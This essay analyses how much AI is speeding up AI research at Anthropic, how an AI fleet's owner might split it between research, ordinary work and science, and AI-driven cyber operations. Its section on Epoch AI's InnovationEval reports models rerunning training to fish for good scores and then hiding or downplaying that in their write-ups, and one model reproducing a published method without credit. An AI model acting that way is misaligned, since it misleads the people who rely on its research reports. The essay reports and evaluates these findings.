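Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how far AI has taken over a leading company's research. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26 per cent of the research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

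The index defines "led" using a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 5 it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of a task, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At level 4, "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.

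The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent may therefore exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If many tasks were near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them to level 4 within a few months. The ratings also involve a lot of judgement, as Epoch AI says of its own ratings, and Anthropic was rating its own product.

The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research gets. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time, Claude does that part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The company would finish its research in 74 per cent of the time, a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true figure is probably higher, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead. But any steps that people still have to do limit how fast the research can go.

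*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year. That is a long way to extrapolate from a few months of one company's ratings, especially since the last steps to autonomy may be the hardest.

Anthropic also counted about 30,000 AI agents running on its systems at once, as part of measuring how well people can oversee them. A third measurement covers how it divides its research compute, including the shares for AI-driven research and safety work. Those shares would show whether the company gives its AI researchers enough chips to test their ideas, but outsiders have not confirmed them. METR had planned to check the split between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates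 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

### METR's assessment of the acceleration

METR went ahead with the rest of its investigation to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use. They took no payment from the company.

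METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The data included models that Anthropic had never released, which METR dated from the day most employees could use them.

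The estimate is sensitive to the choice of method and data. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes a related worry that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025. Not everyone on the METR team agreed with the conclusion, and the team said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

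METR then estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. In an earlier article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had considered other explanations, including a fluke, a company catching up with its rivals, and larger training runs. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, by October 2026.

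This 80 per cent is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The figure also applies only to the increase in speed. If the company is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI explains 80 per cent of the additional 0.9, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

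Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions, was free to reveal that the redactions mattered, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. These are reasons to trust that METR reported its view honestly, but they don't enable the public to find mistakes in that view.

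Anthropic's assessment was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

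### How much faster would researchers have to work?

If AI has made models improve twice as fast, the people who build them must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers their speedup from the models' overall rate of improvement. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because the software gets better. Training compute did not grow any faster, so software had to account for the whole speedup. If software had provided half of the earlier progress, it would need to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If it had provided two thirds, two and a half times as fast would be enough.

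Labour is in turn only one input to better software. Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight, so labour must increase by the square of the speedup in software. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speedup of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as the company uses up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes slightly more labour each month. Cotra estimates that the necessary increase is roughly tenfold for late 2026. This means that every researcher would think, type and hold meetings ten times as fast, which would add far more labour than hiring nine colleagues for each one.

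Anthropic employees report gains of this size. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. In the formulas, a twelvefold increase in labour would make software improve 3.9 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 2.5 times as fast under complements, which is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. But the polls measure how fast people feel they work. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave even a proper staff survey little weight, because the sample was small and people judge their own speedup badly.

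Counts of code avoid that problem but can overstate gains in productivity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. The company itself said this increase was almost certainly larger than the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity at METR, tried several economic models of how coding fits into research. Every model implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That leaves a wide range of possible values, and colleagues at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

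One reason to take the acceleration seriously despite all this is that the forecasters were not inclined to find a doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt had also thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's systems made its employees four times as productive.

### Did extra compute do much of the work?

METR ruled out the computing power used to train models as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that research experiments also use compute, and that a sensible company would have increased that compute as soon as AI made its researchers more productive. Researchers who can program ten ideas in the time one used to take also need enough chips to test all ten.

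Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas formula. If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, which together double it. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase and compute for 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI labour and 36 per cent to additional experiments, and leaves 20 per cent for other causes.

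On this argument, a smaller gain in researchers' productivity would also be enough to double software progress. AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive if research compute stayed fixed, but only twice as productive if compute grew in step with labour.

Its weakest assumption is that the company could keep getting more chips at the same cost. That assumption did not hold in a year when the rental price of AI chips rose by 30 per cent in a few months and chips taken from customers meant lost sales. A company facing steeply rising costs would add less compute, so AI labour would account for more of the acceleration. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of the amount to restore AI's share to 80 per cent.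 That seems too steep even for 2026.

Tadepalli still has to show that research compute grew faster than before. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the company had been adding chips quickly in earlier years too. Growth at the old rate would sustain the old pace of progress, so it could not explain an acceleration. No public figures separate Anthropic's research compute from its other compute over the whole period.

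Part of the disagreement is about how much of the gain to credit to AI. If the company bought the chips only because AI had produced more ideas to test, it is reasonable to credit AI with the entire gain, and METR may have done so. But an owner who assigns AI copies to research without also setting aside chips for their experiments should expect much less acceleration than Anthropic achieved.

METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in experiments over the next twelve months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats the absence of obvious bottlenecks as a central part of the finding. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a company that can keep adding research compute may see no bottleneck even if the two inputs are strong complements. One researcher METR interviewed described the team as "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on code.

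### Can AI do a research project alone?

Epoch AI tested whether AI can supply the other item on that researcher's list, ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an experiment in which an AI agent has to invent a training method as good as one that people published recently. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had finished their training without seeing the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time, worth several thousand dollars, and no internet access. They had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and interpret the results.

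Neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent after Owen and Bye corrected for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The longer report, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives the corresponding figure for Fable 5 as 2 per cent, which is no real improvement.

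Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their working notes showed they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company using such researchers would have to check every claimed success, and any false one it missed would waste further experiments.

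Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method from memory without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Carrying out a research idea was evidently still difficult for them even when they already knew the idea.

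The test covers only one method and sets a high bar. People published SDPO because it worked, and nobody knows how many attempts by other researchers failed for each success like that. A typical human researcher with 3,000 hours of chip time might not have matched it either. Still, two case studies on other questions had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asking that paper's authors to grade the answer. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

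These failures are compatible with METR's finding that progress has doubled. Epoch AI tested whether a model can replace a researcher for a whole project, whereas METR examined a company in which people still choose the ideas and AI does a growing share of the testing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, too, found AI unable to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw "signs of life". AI assistance is therefore already likely to bring large gains, but a feedback loop without people would need an ability that the models in Epoch AI's test lacked. Models have been improving quickly, and Owen and Bye think the ones they tested would score far better than those of a year earlier.

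### How much of the fleet would research take?

AI agents that do research currently use few chips, far fewer than the experiments they help to run. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents produces 100 tokens a second, and Claude needs about five times as much computing power as Kimi K2.6, the agents need the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100 chips. That is less than 2 per cent of what the company had at the end of 2025.

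Human-level AI would raise the agents' share, because copies could choose ideas as well as write programs. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, an owner who relied entirely on AI labour would get the most progress from a fixed number of research chips by using 55 per cent of them to run copies and 45 per cent for experiments. If labour and experiments are complements, the copies' share falls as each copy needs less computing power. If that share started at half, it would fall to about a third when a copy needed a tenth of the computing power, and to about a fifth when it needed a hundredth. Research could then use most of an owner's chips while running only a minority of the copies those chips could support.

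All of this assumes that the owner trains its own models. An army or manufacturer that runs someone else's model can use AI researchers to make the model cheaper to operate or better at particular tasks, but may have neither the right nor the chips to train a successor. The feedback loop from AI research to better AI is then much weaker, and other uses of the fleet look better by comparison.

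## Would ordinary paid work outrank scientific research?

Apart from AI research, an owner could sell the fleet's labour to ordinary employers or use it for other science, such as mathematics, drug design and new materials. Leaders of the largest AI companies usually emphasise the science. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that AI could cure all diseases, and Sam Altman has written that its effect on scientific progress may "surpass everything else". In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expected most of AI's economic value, at every stage, to come from ordinary jobs. They also expected AI to take over a large share of those jobs before it took over research.

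### How much growth comes from research?

American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. More and better equipment for each worker explains about half of that. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional labour and equipment cannot explain, grew by 0.8 per cent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of this to research paid for by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett attribute another 0.2 points to publicly funded research. Research therefore accounts for half of total factor productivity growth, but only about 20 per cent of the growth in output per hour. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of known techniques supply much of the rest.

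The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the input rises by 1 per cent. It is about 0.6 for labour, and Erdil and Barnett put it at about a fifth of that, or 0.12, for research. Doubling the labour supply would then raise output by 52 per cent (2^0.6), while doubling research would raise it by 9 per cent (2^0.12). A company has a further reason to prefer ordinary work, because most of the benefit of research goes to people who did not pay for it.

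These figures compare the total value of the two kinds of work. An owner with a limited number of AI workers needs to know what one more would add, and by that measure research looks better. Increasing ordinary labour by 1 per cent raises output by 0.6 per cent. The same money would buy 20 per cent more research labour and raise output by 2.2 per cent (1.2^0.12). This overstates the advantage, because the research elasticity covers laboratories and equipment as well as people, and 20 per cent more researchers in the same laboratories would achieve less. The gain also takes years. A company that sells labour by the month would still choose ordinary work, but a government trying to raise national income has a good case for research.

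### Could AI do a scientist's job first?

Erdil and Barnett base their prediction about the order of automation on the tasks scientists do. They took the 14 tasks that O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged whether someone could do each by abstract reasoning alone, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. They judged that only six could be done this way, including writing articles and applying for grants. Standardising drug dosages and procedures was the only one of the five most important tasks in that group.

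They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. Much of the work again needed either physical presence or skilled use of a computer over long projects. They argued that by the time AI could do all that, it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

Erdil and Barnett say their labels are guesses, and their test of abstract reasoning is too narrow for this question. A human-level AI can do any task at a computer, so it could plan a study of a disease, a task they marked as failing. Of the eight tasks that failed, only three clearly require physical laboratory work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating equipment such as electron microscopes. The others mix desk work with physical work. If computer tasks count, a fleet could do well over half of a medical scientist's job, though it would still depend on people for the experiments.

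### Objections and answers

Critics replied that the first systems would be used for research because they would be scarce. If human-level AI is expensive to run at first, buyers will use it where workers are paid the most, and AI researchers earn some of the highest salaries anywhere. Mistakes are also far less serious in research than in a job like surgery, and AI companies have years of records of their own research that they could use to train AI to do it.

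Another objection was that past growth is a poor guide to what AI could add. A human scientist takes nearly three decades to educate, can think hard for only a few hours a day, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. If those limits held research back, its modest contribution to growth since 1988 reflects a shortage of scientists more than a shortage of useful discoveries to make. Some readers added that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its effect on national income, and that a state competing with rivals would care more about research on chips and weapons than about total output.

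Barnett answered some of this. He agreed that AI would eventually match or surpass people at practically everything, but saw no reason why this should make research its most valuable use. He did not claim that technological progress matters little, but argued that it also depends on the infrastructure, tools and labour needed to run experiments and spread inventions. To settle the question, he proposed comparing how much output would rise if AI automated only research with how much it would rise if AI automated all other labour.

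This answers the point about cancer well, because a cure helps nobody until factories make it and nurses deliver it, but it is a weaker answer to the point about scarcity. Automating all ordinary labour would take many times more copies than automating research, and an owner with 5 million copies could not do it. The objection about rivals also stands, since Erdil and Barnett measure only economic value. They addressed the software feedback loop, but expected a shortage of experiments to stop it early.

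### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out how an economy would divide scarce computing power once AI can do every kind of work. He separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if holding the amount of it fixed would either stop the economy from growing or make the work's value rise without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, moving goods, national security and science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Restrepo suggests hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and possibly academic economics.

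Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing and that any task needs only a finite amount of it. Under these assumptions, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. If it left one bottleneck to a fixed number of people, that work would become more and more valuable as everything else expanded, until it was worth using chips for it. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently if enough of them will do it for less than the chips would cost. So while computing power is scarce, a job may not be worth automating even if it can be automated.

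The theory also gives a best division between science and production. Science raises the productivity of everything else, but discoveries become harder to find as knowledge grows. If β measures how quickly they become harder and *s* is the share of computing power that goes to science, long-run output is proportional to

s^(1/β) × (1 − s)

The first part is the benefit of better technology, and the second is the computing power left for production. If future output counts as much as present output, the product is largest when

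s = 1 ÷ (1 + β)

Restrepo's full formula adds the discount rate to the denominator, so an impatient society does a little less science. In this model, 1/β is the elasticity of output with respect to research, so Erdil and Barnett's figures can be used in it directly.

| Rise in output from 1 per cent more research | β | Best long-run share for science |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 per cent, from Erdil and Barnett's own estimate | 8.3 | 11% |
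| 0.3 per cent, if research explains all growth in total factor productivity | 3.3 | 23% |
| 1 per cent, an invented optimistic case | 1.0 | 50% |

Ordinary production gets most of the computing power in the first two cases, as Erdil and Barnett would expect. But science gets at least twice the share that research now has of spending on labour, which is about 5 per cent. Restrepo also finds that science should get more than its long-run share at the start, because an early discovery raises output for longer. The model thus supports putting research first for a period and then giving production the larger share.

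There are two reasons not to expect a real owner to follow this schedule. First, Restrepo calculates what would be best for the whole economy, whereas a company earns only a fraction of what its discoveries are worth to others. Second, the model assumes computers can control whatever machines a task requires. In the first years of human-level AI, robots will be scarcer than the model assumes, and additional computing power will do less for sciences that depend on physical experiments.

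### What customers use AI for

AI companies already sell mostly ordinary work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what Claude produced. When people used Claude for work, they most often got documents and reports (20 per cent of conversations), explanations (9 per cent) and drafts of emails (7 per cent). About a third of conversations were personal on weekdays, and nearly half were at weekends.

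Computer and mathematical occupations, such as programming, account for the largest share of Claude's use, at about 30 per cent, but 4 per cent of American jobs. Drivers, cooks and builders account for very little of it. The mix of work is broader on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. According to Xponent21's *What Do People Use Claude Cowork For?*, business operations made up 33.4 per cent of 1.2 million sessions in July 2026, writing and other content 16.4 per cent, and software development 8.7 per cent.

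The Economic Index also gives some indication of which customers an owner short of chips would serve first. Work conversations generally use more tokens in better-paid occupations. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. Pharmacists are an exception. They earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. If wages were a fair guide to the value of an answer, a token used for a pharmacist's tasks would be worth over 50 times as much as one used for a statistical assistant's. Wages are a rough guide at best, since a conversation may save a minute or a day, but some paid work clearly needs far less computing power than other work of similar value.

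Scientists also use AI heavily, though there are few of them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found scientific occupations overrepresented relative to their share of employment.

Much of what scientists ask AI to do is ordinary office work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) sorted 207,000 research sessions by task. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), data analysis accounted for a third of the sessions in the ordinary Claude app and nearly half of those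 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Generating ideas accounted for 4.2 and 2.1 per cent respectively, although the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered it the most important activity for discovery. An owner who trains a good general assistant for office customers therefore gets much of a research assistant as well.

### Did ordinary jobs go first?

Erdil and Barnett predicted that several waves of automation would displace workers on a large scale before AI greatly accelerated science. By late 2026, no such wave had reached the American labour market as a whole. HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0 per cent in November, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. According to Fortune, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with nearly 160 million payroll jobs.

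Layoff figures understate AI's effect on employment, because a company can also shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. The companies got the most value when they reorganised jobs around AI. Goldman Sachs also saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The first jobs under pressure are those in which AI is cheap and an occasional mistake does little harm. They are not the jobs the economy most needs to automate, since Restrepo lists design and customer support as supplementary work.

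Low unemployment is also weaker evidence against automation than it looks. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI roughly doubles economic growth. People whose tasks disappear can move to other tasks or jobs.

Anthropic has added a large amount of AI labour and still needs people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior technical positions made up a smaller share of its hiring, but human attention now limited the agents' output. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

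Meanwhile, AI had produced major research results. In September 2026 it solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry prizes of $1 million each, and in November a proof made with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s.

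Physics has had similar results. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) recalls challenging AI companies to complete a particle physics calculation that looked too laborious to be practical. Claude completed it within about a month.

Routine office work proved surprisingly hard for AI agents. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a writer asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Claude struggled to copy the text, while OpenAI's agent copied it but invented the footnotes. According to the same article, the longest tasks AI could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter when it had to work by looking at a screen than in METR's main tests. Later models are much better at this kind of work, but even the best models of November failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

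Erdil and Barnett's prediction that ordinary work would come before research was therefore wrong for mathematics and theoretical computer science. It looks doubtful for AI research, where Claude already leads a quarter of the work at Anthropic, but it could still prove correct for laboratory science. They were right that science takes more than reasoning, but they seem to have underestimated how much of research is reasoning and how long jobs last after AI can do most of their tasks. Their expectation that ordinary work would bring in most of the money has held up well.

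### Why mathematics received so much effort

A $1 million Millennium Prize is worth little to a large AI company. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. Few customers want to pay for a theorem, and anyone can use a published proof for free.

Mathematics has an unusual advantage as a training ground because a computer can check a proof written in formal language. A developer can therefore have a model attempt thousands of problems, reward the successful attempts, and repeat the process without paying an expert to mark each one. No comparable method works for newspaper articles, because readers disagree about what is good. Epoch AI expects slower progress in writing than in coding partly for this reason and partly because less money is at stake. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about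 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000, so the payroll that AI might replace is roughly nine times larger in software.

Coding is lucrative and easy to check, which makes it an obvious priority. Mathematics is also easy to check but isn't lucrative. However, the careful reasoning a model learns from it may carry over to code and AI research. No public data show how large that benefit is.

Publicity is the more visible motive. In the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes AI companies as using proofs to showcase their models' scientific ability. A famous problem is ideal for this because generations of experts have failed to solve it, so nobody disputes its difficulty. A company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars may find such a proof a better advertisement than another benchmark score. In that case, the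 proof's commercial value is mostly in marketing, and its strategic value is in whatever the model learned while producing it.

Such successes can also make AI look more useful to scientists than it is. A company can choose problems that suit its system from thousands of open ones, whereas a working scientist usually needs the answer to a particular one. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes academic scientists who see a gap between the headlines and their own attempts. Schwartz, a physicist, got better results by letting Claude look for problems that suited it. Claude found uses for the same exact calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these links were correct but unremarkable at first, and Schwartz needed experts in each field to direct the work towards questions that mattered to them.

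### Laboratories and patients

A large part of science happens away from the computer. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 44 per cent said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent and shrunk for only about a quarter.

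Hall points out that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The hours saved are also the scientists' own estimates. Among scientists who save time, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work. Someone in that group who saves seven hours has less than five and a quarter left.

Results can be checked faster in mathematics than in biology. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Hall that a proof can be confirmed with formal rules, whereas scientists have to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. Automated laboratories exist, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says they can do only some experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be extremely expensive. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

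In Anthropic's economic model, widespread adoption of current AI could raise scientific output about twofold in computing and statistics and 1.4-fold in chemistry. If AI took over every non-physical stage of research, output could rise 15- to 16-fold in the most computational fields but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in those laboratory fields spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work. If everything else became instant and the physical work stayed the same, they could complete projects 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's higher estimate for these fields depends on its assumptions about costs and how tasks combine. The model's scenarios assume a fixed research budget and leave out part of the cost of equipment and materials.

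Medical research is also slowed by the need to test treatments on people. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug it found with AI and hopes will treat lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. More AI labour could help the company find suitable patients and prepare its application, but measuring whether the drug slows scarring over a year would still take a year.

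That delay counts heavily against drug discovery for an owner short of chips, because a new drug may earn nothing until the chips are obsolete. A patent can make the wait worthwhile for a drug company, which is one reason an AI developer might prefer to sell computing power to such companies and let them take the risk.

AI can still get more out of a fixed number of experiments by choosing better ones. Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials has reached the market. If AI could identify likely failures in advance and raise the success rate to one in five, trials using the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many new medicines. But AI would need the results of many more trials like rentosertib's to learn which signs predict failure.

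## Would cyber operations and codebreaking come before physical weapons?

An AI system can start searching a program for security flaws on the day the system is ready. The search requires a copy of the program and enough inference compute to run the system, whereas a new missile needs a test range and a factory. Codebreaking, the search for weaknesses in the mathematics that keeps messages secret, is also computer work. Both uses could therefore begin long before AI systems changed what an army can build.

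The work also divides easily among copies. Suppose each attempt has one chance in a thousand of finding a particular flaw. For *n* independent attempts,

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − 0.999^n

If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts give about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success, a thousand give 63 per cent and five thousand give over 99 per cent. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so the real gains would level off sooner. Still, 1 per cent of a fleet of 5 million is 50,000 copies, more specialists than most states could recruit.

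Success in cyber operations is often easy to check. If a flaw lets outsiders into a program, a trial on a test machine will show it. Codebreaking results vary more in how easily they can be checked. Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced two in July 2026. The model completed an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. It also found a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Anthropic said that neither affected any system in use. On the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green said that anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, which takes a few hours. The AES result was harder to check. A formal proof would help, but experts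 would still have to check that it proved the right statement.

### Who pays for finding flaws, repairs, spying and sabotage?

Software companies hire testers and reward outsiders who report flaws, and some governments buy information about flaws to exploit them. The market for repairing flaws is larger, because every organisation that runs software needs repairs, though users of free software rarely pay for its upkeep. Spying has few lawful customers other than governments, which do much of it themselves and buy tools for the rest. Sabotage, such as disabling a power grid, has almost no lawful customers outside armed forces and intelligence agencies.

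A bank will pay no more to fix a flaw in its software than it expects the flaw to cost. Keeping the same flaw secret could be worth far more to a state, which may be able to use it to read a rival's messages for years. But secrecy may also leave the state's own banks and hospitals exposed if they run the same software.

A state that secretly knows of a software flaw loses its advantage when the software's owner repairs the flaw. The advantage shrinks if a rival also finds it and keeps it secret, since each side can then use it against the other. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that one or the other happens, the state has a 53 per cent chance of still holding the flaw exclusively after six months. If many AI fleets are searching and the monthly chance rises to 30 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. Large fleets would make secret flaws easier to find but less valuable to store,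 so a state would have more reason to use them soon.

Codebreaking keeps some of its value even after the target switches to stronger encryption. A spy who recorded encrypted messages in 2026 can still read them in 2030 if someone finds a way to break the old encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

A successful codebreaker would also have good reason to keep the break secret, since sabotage would alert everyone that they needed to change their systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, expects that if China broke widely used encryption first, it would use the break for intelligence and perhaps to steal AI models, and would almost certainly avoid visible disruption. A state might prepare sabotage early but hold it back for a war, while spying is useful immediately.

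### How long a head start did Mythos give defenders?

Mythos could find and exploit flaws in a very wide range of software by itself, so the companies that got early access in April 2026 could search their own products before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI later took a similar approach with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber security, and that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

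Such a head start lasts until somebody releases an equally capable model without restrictions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In October, open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separately compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. It finds a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder.

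If the October lag applied to Mythos, an open-weight model would have matched its April abilities by October or November. Six months is long enough to repair a web browser many times over, so Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes too far in concluding that there was little point in arguing over who should have access. But six months is a short time for a hospital with old equipment, and the official warnings were about organisations like that. In June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said the timeline was months, not years. More than 100 companies gave the same timescale in an August letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several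 of the signatories sell AI to defenders, so they have a commercial interest in the warning that the Five Eyes agencies lack.

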